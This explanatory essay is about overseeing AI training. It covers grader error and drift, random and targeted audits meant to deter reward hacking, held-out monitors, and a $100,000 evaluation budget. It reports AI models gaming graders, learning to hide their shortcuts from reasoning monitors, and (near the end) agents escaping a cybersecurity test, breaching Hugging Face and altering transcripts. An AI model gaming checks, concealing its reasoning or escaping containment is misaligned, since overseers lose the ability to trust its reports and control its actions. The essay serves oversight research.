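The result depends on a pattern in Zalando's data, where measures with more shared luck also tended to follow the long-term goal more closely. The pattern could be reversed elsewhere. For example, customers who click more may also buy more, even though clickbait raises clicks and lowers sales. The real data come from one company's archive, and only about 10% of the variation in its measured long-term effects reflected true differences. When Provenzano compared the methods on further real experiments from the archive, they ranked in nearly the same order as in the simulation, but no single difference was statistically significant.

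### When the gap moves

All these corrections assume that the relationship between the cheap and expensive measurements stays the same once measured, but optimising for the cheap signal tends to change it. Correcting an average also doesn't reduce the incentive to game the signal, because subtracting 21 points from every score leaves the order unchanged and the same tricks still work.

Suppose the developer trains the agent from the first example for another month, and the grader's pass rate rises from 82% to 92%. Subtracting the old gap of 21 points gives an estimate of 71% good work, which could be wrong even if the agent has really improved. The grader originally passed 21 of every 39 bad pieces of work, or 54%. If it still passes 54% of bad work, a 92% pass rate means that about 83% of the work is good, and the gap has shrunk to about 9 points because there is less bad work to pass by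 mistake. But if the agent has only learned to make bad work look good, the true rate is still 61% and the gap has grown to 31 points.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines still treat a model judge's verdicts as the truth or use only rough corrections. The paper instead builds the grader's rates of correct and mistaken passes into the estimate. This helps when the agent has honestly improved, but old error rates don't help if it has learned to fool the grader. With 200 fresh labels, the developer could easily tell 83% from 61%.

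Sigerson and colleagues describe the same problem in surrogate indices. A company might learn from past experiments that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, seven-day activity will rise, but it will no longer predict 60-day activity in the same way. The workshop's experts thought that a surrogate index works well only for experiments similar to those that produced it, and that even then it can go out of date.

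Graders can become less accurate even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined three base models with three training methods to train nine judges on maths answers from older, weaker models. All nine were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers instead of the older ones improved accuracy on the newer answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

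The overseer can also change the gap by accident. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts in the examples given to a model judge. A higher share of "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy of the same answers by up to 26.8 points, without improving the judge's agreement with people.

Correcting for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, requires fewer labels but can make a judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that this correction lowered a judge's score for finding the best summaries of 20 articles from 0.52 to 0.43, because the longer summaries were better.

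Each version of a system therefore needs its own random sample of labels if its score will affect a decision. The overseer also needs new labels after changing the grader, its instructions or the mix of tasks. Experts can't label a new sample at every training step, but they may not need to. In the earlier example of a trick that starts in one attempt in 1,000 and doubles its odds every round, a batch of 200 labels has an 18% chance of including the trick at the start. After five rounds the trick appears in 3% of attempts, so a batch will almost certainly include it, with about six cases on average. By the tenth round it appears in half of attempts. Labelling a batch every five rounds would give the developer a good chance to stop it in time, provided the experts recognise it.

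The overseer can detect drift by comparing the gap in each new batch with the gap in earlier ones. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21 to 31 points, each batch needs about 300 labels; for a rise from 21 to 26 points, it needs about 1,100. Small changes between neighbouring batches are easy to miss, so it helps to compare each batch with the first one as well as the previous one. An estimate from fresh labels alone remains unbiased even when the drift is too small to detect. Adding old labels reduces the margin of error but can bias the estimate towards the old gap.

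A sudden rise in the grader's scores or in answer length is a good reason to order labels early. The lack of a sudden rise is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because an agent can learn to exploit the grader while both figures still look normal.

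## Random audits: how rare checks can deter gaming

A developer who corrects a grader's average with expert labels learns how much of the work is good, but the agent still gains as much from gaming as before. The same expert checks can change that if they affect the agent's score. In an audit, an overseer applies a resource-intensive check to a sample of cases that an easier method has already scored, and lowers the score of any case found to be gamed. If the agent can't tell which cases the overseer will check, gaming any of them becomes risky.

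### When gaming stops paying

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds the benefit of using the time another way.

The same reasoning gives a condition for audits. Suppose honest work scores *h* on average, and gamed work scores *g* if nobody catches it and *c* if somebody does. If the overseer audits a share *p* of cases and always recognises gaming, gamed work averages (1 − *p*)*g* + *pc*. Gaming stops paying once

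*p* > (*g* − *h*)/(*g* − *c*).

If honest work scores 0.6, undetected gaming scores 1 and detected gaming scores −*L*, the audit rate has to exceed 0.4/(1 + *L*) for honest work to score higher on average than gaming. If an audit detects gaming only with probability *s*, the rate has to exceed 0.4/[*s*(1 + *L*)].

| Share of gaming an audit recognises | Caught work scores 0 | Caught work scores −1 | Caught work scores −9 |
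|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 20% | impossible | 100% | 20% |

Large penalties seem to make very rare audits sufficient, but they also hit honest agents when the auditor makes a mistake. If the auditor who recognises half of all gaming also wrongly flags 5% of honest work, the required audit rate with the largest penalty rises from 8% to about 9%, and each mistake takes an average of 9.6 points from an honest agent. The formula also depends on people caring only about the average result. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction affects crime more than the size of the punishment. If that is right, a 4% audit rate with a penalty of −9 would deter people less than a 20% rate with a penalty of −1.

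An overseer can also save money by checking only the reports that someone would have a reason to fake. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers a firm whose profits outsiders can see only by paying for an audit. Under the best contract with fixed audit rules, the firm pays investors a set amount, and they audit it only when it says it can't pay. Nobody needs to audit a firm that pays in full, because it gains nothing by overstating its profits. An AI system does gain by overstating the quality of its work, so the overseer needs to audit only work that passes.

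Townsend also shows that auditing at random can be better than a fixed rule. Suppose a firm has 80 and owes 50. If it claims to have only 30 and pays that, it keeps 50 instead of the 30 it would keep by paying in full. If investors can take everything from a firm they catch lying, auditing just over 40% of such claims is enough to make lying unprofitable. They can't audit much less often than that, because a firm can't lose more than it has.

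### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom they choose and pay themselves. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for a report, but measuring the pollution properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the state regulator. They studied 473 plants for two years and randomly chose about half for the new system. They assigned each of these plants a random auditor, whom they paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew that 20% would be repeated, but not which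 ones. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees a report and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%.

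Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the old system raise the estimated reduction, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors. But the experiment can't show that repeating 20% of readings would have been enough by itself. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win business. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the financial penalty had its own effect.

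### Learning from rare checks

AI researchers have also considered using resource-intensive checks only rarely during training. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues proposed studying agents that see their true reward on only a small share of attempts and have to rely on more easily obtained clues for the rest.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, Paul Christiano suggests choosing the checks at random. After the system has acted, a random draw decides whether a person examines the case and uses it for training. As long as the system can't predict the draw, the cases it learns from don't noticeably differ from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the examined cases should behave well on the others. *Human in counterfactual loop*, also on Arbital, points out that a person who examines few cases can think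 longer about each.

If the system learns only from audited cases, it gets no reward for fooling the routine grader, whatever the audit rate, and the overseer doesn't need to add a penalty. But at a 4% audit rate, the system learns from only one attempt in 25.

### Random audits in recent experiments

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved that a grader's verdicts alone can't reveal gaming, because the training record would look the same whether the passing answers were right or wrong. They then tested audits on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. After ordinary training, 99.4% of answers passed but only 2.2% were correct.

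The researchers then audited a random quarter of the passing answers. They used the gamed ones to estimate which changes to the model made gaming more likely, and pushed training in the opposite direction. This raised correctness to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they audited every passing answer. The gaming mostly took one simple form, so a few detected cases were probably unusually informative.

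Random audits did much worse in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A model wrote 16 answers to each programming problem and could pass by including its own test function, which the grader then ran. At the start, the model gamed about a quarter of its answers. Passing answers scored 3.5 and failing ones 0.5. The table shows the results after 40 training steps, with ranges where the researchers did three runs.

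| Passing answers audited | Score if caught | Gamed answers in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A random third | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| A third, starting with problems that had the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |
| All | 0.5 | 1–21% |
| All | −2.5 | 0% |

The audit condition helps to explain why auditing a random third was not enough. A model that adds a fake test function can still try to solve the problem, and if its solution is right, an audit brings no penalty. If the solution is wrong, the trick raises the score from 0.5 to 3.5, or lowers it to −2.5 if an audit catches it. The audit rate must therefore exceed 3/6, or 50%, to deter the trick.

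If a caught answer scores 0.5, like any other failure, the condition requires an audit rate above 100%, because gaming never scores lower than failing honestly. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that some gaming remained even when they audited every passing answer. To deter gaming on problems the model can't solve, a caught answer has to score lower than an honest failure.

The targeted audits worked because the training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others for the same problem. A gamed answer gets a push of 3.75 units if it is the only one of 16 to pass, but 0.56 if 12 pass. Auditing problems with few passes therefore reverses the strongest pushes towards gaming. Targeting also used about half as many audits as random selection, because the number of passing answers to check fell as gaming disappeared. The audit rate still had to be high enough, since targeted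 audits of 20% of passing answers stopped the gaming, while audits of 10% left it at 40–45%.

In a second task, on arithmetic, random audits again failed and targeted ones succeeded. An adapted version of Moya and colleagues' method also failed, and gaming rose to 65%. This wasn't a direct test of the original method, which had made the model collapse within one training step.

Li and colleagues also tried learning only from audited problems, which is close to Christiano's proposal except that they chose the problems by the number of passes. Gaming almost disappeared in this single run, but the model's answers grew so long that 34% of its answers to new problems gave no result, nearly always because they reached the length limit.

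An overseer may be able to predict whether an audit plan will work. For 39 runs, Li and colleagues calculated whether the plan would push the starting model towards gaming or away from it. The calculation matched the outcome of 33 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded a prediction before training. Each run used a small model and one of these two tasks.

### Why rare penalties are weaker in training

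Employees who hear about a 4% audit rate and a heavy penalty may behave honestly without ever being audited. But training changes a model only through the scores it receives, so a penalty has no effect until an audit catches it gaming.

A larger penalty for caught gaming lets an overseer audit a smaller share of attempts, but it saves almost no audits overall when the agent has to learn the penalty from experience. Suppose the overseer wants gamed work to average 0.5, slightly below the 0.6 for honest work. This takes a 25% audit rate if caught work scores −1, or 5% if it scores −9. The larger penalty makes scores much noisier, because most gamed attempts earn 1 and a few earn −9. By the formula used earlier to compare two coding models, detecting the difference between gamed and honest work takes about 780 attempts of each kind with the smaller penalty and 3,920 with the larger one. Either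 way, the overseer needs about 390 audits in total.

Raising the penalty without lowering the audit rate should help more, but GRPO limits the effect. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of eight, no penalty can push an answer down by more than 2.47 units. In an example from Li and colleagues, four answers are gamed and four fail, and an audit catches one gamed answer and scores it −5.94. That answer gets a push of −2.42, but the three uncaught ones each get +0.59, partly because the penalty has lowered the average they are compared with.

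Because of this limit, an audit plan can fail even when it seems to make the average score for gaming more than low enough to deter it. In one test on the programming task, the researchers audited all the passing answers to a random 40% of problems and gave each gamed answer they caught a score of −11.5. Gamed answers then scored −2.5 on average, far below the 0.5 for an honest failure, yet gaming persisted in both runs.

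Another method adjusts the pushes after this calculation and enlarges each adjustment to make up for the problems it didn't audit. On average, this has the same effect as auditing everything. In the arithmetic task, it reduced gaming to about 2% or less, but the model's success rate on new problems was 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with targeted audits. Auditing every passing answer gave results within about two points of the targeted audits, so the loss came from the randomness of the adjustments and how the method spread its audits.

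Language models can also read rules, so a stated penalty may deter them before they incur it. In the cybersecurity audit by Kouremetis, models attempted to cheat much less often when the instructions threatened automatic failure, although those instructions also made the rules clearer. A model that behaves well only because of the threat has a reason to work out when nobody is checking.

Audits can make gaming harder to find if they catch only its clumsier forms. Suppose an overseer audits 20% of cases, and gaming scores −4 if caught and 1 if not. Audits catch crude tricks every time but subtle tricks only one time in ten, so crude tricks average 0 and subtle tricks average 0.9. Honest work averages 0.6. If each round of training weights attempts by their average score, crude tricks disappear after the first round, while the ratio of subtle tricks to honest work grows by half every round.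 If subtle tricks start as one attempt in 1,000, they make up about 77% of attempts after 20 rounds. Audits would then find gaming in only about 8% of the cases they examine.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using a strong check that they treated as reliable, and they warn that training would push a model towards any blind spots in that check. Another approach is to train the auditor against a model that looks for ways to fool it, as in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026). With the method's default settings, the rate of gaming on coding tasks was still 18.4%. Making the opposing model more aggressive lowered this only to 17.5%, and the share of coding problems solved fell from 38.4% to 35.8%.

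## Which signals to train on and which to keep for checking

If an auditor's verdicts affect an agent's training, the agent can learn to fool the auditor too, so the developer needs another way to find out whether the training worked. A *held-out signal* is one that the developer uses to check a system but never to train it. American officials use NAEP in a similar way, to check score gains on tests that teachers have reason to coach for.

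The AI researcher Matt MacDermott has illustrated the difference between training on a test and keeping it for checking. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce a well-behaved model, and a test passes 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of the others. If the developer tries many methods and discards every model that fails, half of the remaining models will be well-behaved. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, and fooling it is easy to learn, nearly every model will pass but still only 10% will be well-behaved.

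Rewarding a pass could also improve some models. If it made half of the bad models behave well and taught the rest to fake good behavior, 55% would be well-behaved, slightly more than if the developer discarded the models that failed. But every model would pass, so the developer couldn't tell from the test whether the true figure was 55% or 10%.

### Google's accidental penalty

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs that a model plans to cheat. Google doesn't penalise models for what they write in this reasoning. In support of this policy, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well.

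Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

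If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacks, since ordinary training can also teach them. OpenAI had reported a similar result in 2025, when it penalised a model for reasoning about cheating on coding tasks and the model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

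### The case for training on monitors

Some alignment researchers think a general ban on training against monitors goes too far. All training for good behaviour rewards a stand-in for it, usually a person's or an AI judge's opinion of the answers. These researchers credit such training with making today's assistants mostly helpful and honest. They argue that developers have to train on imperfect signals anyway, so they should focus on choosing which ones to use. Refusing to train on a good cheating detector may also leave in place cheating that training could have removed.

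A developer who catches a model cheating has alternatives to penalising it. Repairing the loophole removes the reward for cheating, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating. Dropping the affected attempts from training is less safe, because attempts that cheat undetected still earn their reward. Another proposal is to train against several different monitors, in the hope that good behaviour is easier to learn than a way to fool them all.

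Some experiments support these researchers. Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, suggest that training on written reasoning leaves it just as useful for monitoring if the training doesn't conflict with the reward for the answer. Rewarding clear writing, for example, needn't conflict with that reward. In Google's accident, the model could still earn a reward for a successful shortcut but was penalised for writing about it, so it gained by not mentioning it. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that varied safety training stopped cheating from spreading into wider misconduct, which also counts in favour of training on imperfect signals.

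The usual reply is that without a held-out signal, nobody can tell whether such training has made a model honest or just harder to catch. Developers who use a monitor to train away everyday faults, such as sloppy work, may also find later that it no longer detects serious deception.

Keeping a monitor out of training helps only if it makes different mistakes from the monitors used in training. Suppose training against one monitor has removed all the bad work it could catch. A second monitor that misses 20% of bad work, independently of the first, will catch 80% of what remains. If the two share a weakness and the second misses 90% of what the first misses, it will catch only 10%. Even researchers who favour training on monitors often want to keep some out of training, so much of the disagreement is about how many.

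### Should safety research have a score?

Researchers can also improve a score without improving what it is meant to measure. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes a score for research on alignment auditing, the search for hidden goals and other concealed flaws in AI models. Researchers would build models with deliberate flaws and have an AI agent investigate them. A new auditing tool would count as progress if it helped the agent find more flaws. Marks argues that without a measure like this, the field can't easily tell which ideas are working or give newcomers a clear task.

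Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. Ngo thinks the biggest advances bring new ways of understanding a subject, and that nobody can list in advance the problems they will solve. Ngo argues that if physicists had settled on measures of progress just after Galileo, they would have missed most of what came later. Marks agreed that bad metrics do harm but defended this one, adding that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real.

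Other commenters had narrower doubts. Fabien Roger expects most methods to find a given flaw either almost always or almost never, so raising the detection rate from 50% to 60% would matter much less than finding a flaw that current methods always miss. Ryan Greenblatt worries that the test models will be too unlike the dangerous ones, since current models are bad at concealing secret aims. The test models also take a lot of work to build. Marks estimates that one took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though another of similar quality might now take 1.5 to 3 months.

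Later work gives Marks some support. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. One language model turns the activity into a short text, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. AI agents with this tool did better than the comparison methods at investigating a deliberately flawed model. The tool also revealed cases where a real product, Claude Opus 4.6, believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

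This is one tool, and Marks helped develop it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved towards measuring its progress with empirical feedback, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, but that choice doesn't show that the method works better. Ngo relies on historical examples, and neither side has compared similar safety projects with and without a score. Anyone who adopts Marks's score could reduce the risk of gaming by developing tools on some flawed models and testing them on others the developers have never seen.

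### How a held-out test wears out

A held-out test can become misleading even if nobody trains on it, because choosing the top scorer partly selects for luck, as happens on Chatbot Arena. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the winning score will be about 3.7 points too high on average, and with 100 versions about 5 points too high. Testing the winner on new questions gives an unbiased score, provided the developer doesn't then go back and choose again.

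Repeated adjustments can do more damage than a single choice. If 100 answer sheets are filled in at random for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best sheet will score about 54%. But someone who knows all 100 scores and nothing about the subject can reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then take the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 60% on average. A developer who keeps every small change that raises a benchmark score can produce the same kind of false gain by accident.

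The developer can limit the damage by deciding in advance how many versions to test and revealing only whether each one passed. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes is 64%. Keeping that overall chance at 5% requires a pass mark strict enough that each bad version has a 0.26% chance of passing.

To check whether old questions have begun to inflate scores, the developer can give the same model 500 old and 500 new questions of similar difficulty. If the model gets about 80% right, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7 points. If there is a clear gap, the developer should stop using the old questions for checking, though they can still be useful in training. Setting a retirement date in advance is safer, because the inflation may be too small to detect but large enough to change which model scores highest.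 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores only after leading models could reproduce some of the answers.

### Dividing a budget of $100,000

A developer with $100,000 to train and check a coding agent could reasonably start by spending half on automatic scores and dividing the rest between expert reviews and trials with real users.

| Signal | Number and price | Total | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
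| Automatic scores | 500,000 at $0.10 | $50,000 | Training the agent |
| Expert reviews during training | 400 at $60 | $24,000 | Checking 100 pieces of work at each of four checkpoints |
| Held-out expert reviews | 200 at $60 | $12,000 | Deciding whether to release |
| Field trials | 14 at $1,000 | $14,000 | Finding faults that appear only in use |

Suppose the grader starts out like the worse one in the earlier example, which passed 82% of the work when 61% was good. Each quarter of the training produces 125,000 automatic scores. Comparing two quarters gives an 80% chance of detecting a change in the pass rate as small as about 0.4 percentage points. But the comparison doesn't show whether the work has improved or the agent has learned to fool the grader.

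The 100 reviews at each checkpoint measure the gap between the grader's pass rate and the experts' to within about 8 points either way. Comparing two checkpoints gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the gap from 21 points to about 39. Combining the first two checkpoints and comparing them with the last two gives the same chance of detecting a rise to about 33. The reviews can therefore miss a serious increase in the gap.

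They are much better at finding new tricks, because one example may be enough for an expert to recognise the problem. If a trick appears in 3% of the work, a batch of 100 has a 95% chance of containing it at least once. At 1%, the chance is 63%.

The developer reviews only 400 of 500,000 attempts, fewer than one in 1,000, which is far too few for penalties to deter gaming. The reviews are more useful for finding loopholes to repair. Once the developer has used them to change the grader or the tasks, the reviews have influenced training, so the developer needs the separate set of 200 for the release decision.

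### What 200 clean reviews prove

The final 200 reviews should cover new tasks chosen at random from the kind of work the agent will do. If 90% of the work is good, the margin of error is about 4 points. Even a perfect result leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. With a true failure rate *f*, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *f*)²⁰⁰.

This probability falls to 5% when *f* is about 1.5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a developer who sees 200 clean reviews therefore can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 failures in a million jobs. If the experts notice only 80% of failures, the upper limit rises to about 1.9%.

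The chance that a flawed version passes also rises if the developer keeps trying. A version that fails 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 200 reviews without a failure. If the developer submits ten such versions, each with fresh tasks, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. Reusing the same 200 tasks after repairing the failures they exposed would be worse, because the repairs might work only on those tasks. A second attempt should therefore cost another $12,000 and face a stricter standard.

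The 14 field trials are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. Even if all 14 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%. But the trials can reveal a common problem that reviewers can't see, such as software that becomes slow as a client adds data. A problem that affects one job in five has a 96% chance of appearing in the trials. They should use the version the developer intends to release, since results from an earlier version may not apply to it.

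### When to stop training

The clearest statistical warning is a rising automatic score combined with a growing gap between the grader and the experts. Genuine improvement normally narrows that gap. The developer could pause training if the gap grew by 10 points or more from the first checkpoint. If the true gap had not changed, each comparison would have about a 4% chance of a false alarm. The rule would detect a true rise of 20 points about 94% of the time, but a rise of 10 points only about half the time. After an alarm, another 100 reviews would cost $6,000, which the developer could cover by dropping six field trials.

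A single confirmed case of an agent altering its tests or lying about what it did should also stop training, even if the averages look good. One case in 100 reviews would suggest about 1,250 cases in that quarter's 125,000 attempts, and further training could make the behaviour more common. The developer should fix the loophole and go back to a version from before the problem started. Penalising the agent for talking about the trick would risk repeating Google's accident.

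This budget split works badly for rare, severe failures. Suppose the agent deletes a client's data in one job in 10,000. The 200 held-out reviews have a 2% chance of including such a case. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 30,000 reviews that find no deletions, which would cost $1.8 million.

It would be better to run an automatic screen on all 500,000 attempts and send the suspicious ones to experts. About 50 attempts would contain the failure. If the screen flagged 500 attempts, including 40 of those 50, experts would find about 24 failures by reading 300 of the flagged attempts, compared with an expected 0.03 by reading 300 random ones. The developer could use the other 300 reviews for 200 scenarios that tempt the agent to do something dangerous and 100 random cases, which might reveal problems that nobody thought to screen for. The developer should keep half of the scenarios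 out of training and use them for the release decision.

Field trials would almost certainly miss such a failure, and a trial that did trigger it could cause real harm. Some of the budget for trials would be better spent on backups and limits on what the agent can delete, which reduce the damage even if the developer never learns the true failure rate.

### What developers do in late 2026

OpenAI's published safeguards combine checks with limits on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely when staff begin to use them, and adds protections against misuse on public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training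 stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Reviews between stages can come too late for a model that causes harm during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) therefore argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. The checkpoints in the $100,000 example serve a similar purpose, but they are meant to catch bad work, while OpenAI also wants to prevent break-ins and loss of control.

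Such a break-in happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor wasn't running at the time. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That increase is modest for a signal that could have given a day's warning, though it is still expensive for a company that trains models at this scale.

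The investigation also found a weakness in using written records as a check. The agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and they researched ways to alter them. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An agent may therefore try to manipulate a record that plays no part in its score because it thinks the record affects its score.

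Written reasoning may also become less informative without any penalty or tampering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

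Anthropic has built monitors that read a model's internal activity and already runs some of them on deployed models. Lindsey's team says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. They are most valuable as a second check because they fail in different ways from monitors of written reasoning, and training a model against them could weaken that advantage.

Outsiders can rarely check whether developers have kept their tests separate from training. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Developers could make those results easier to interpret by publishing which tests and monitors influenced training, and how many versions of the model they tried on each held-out test.
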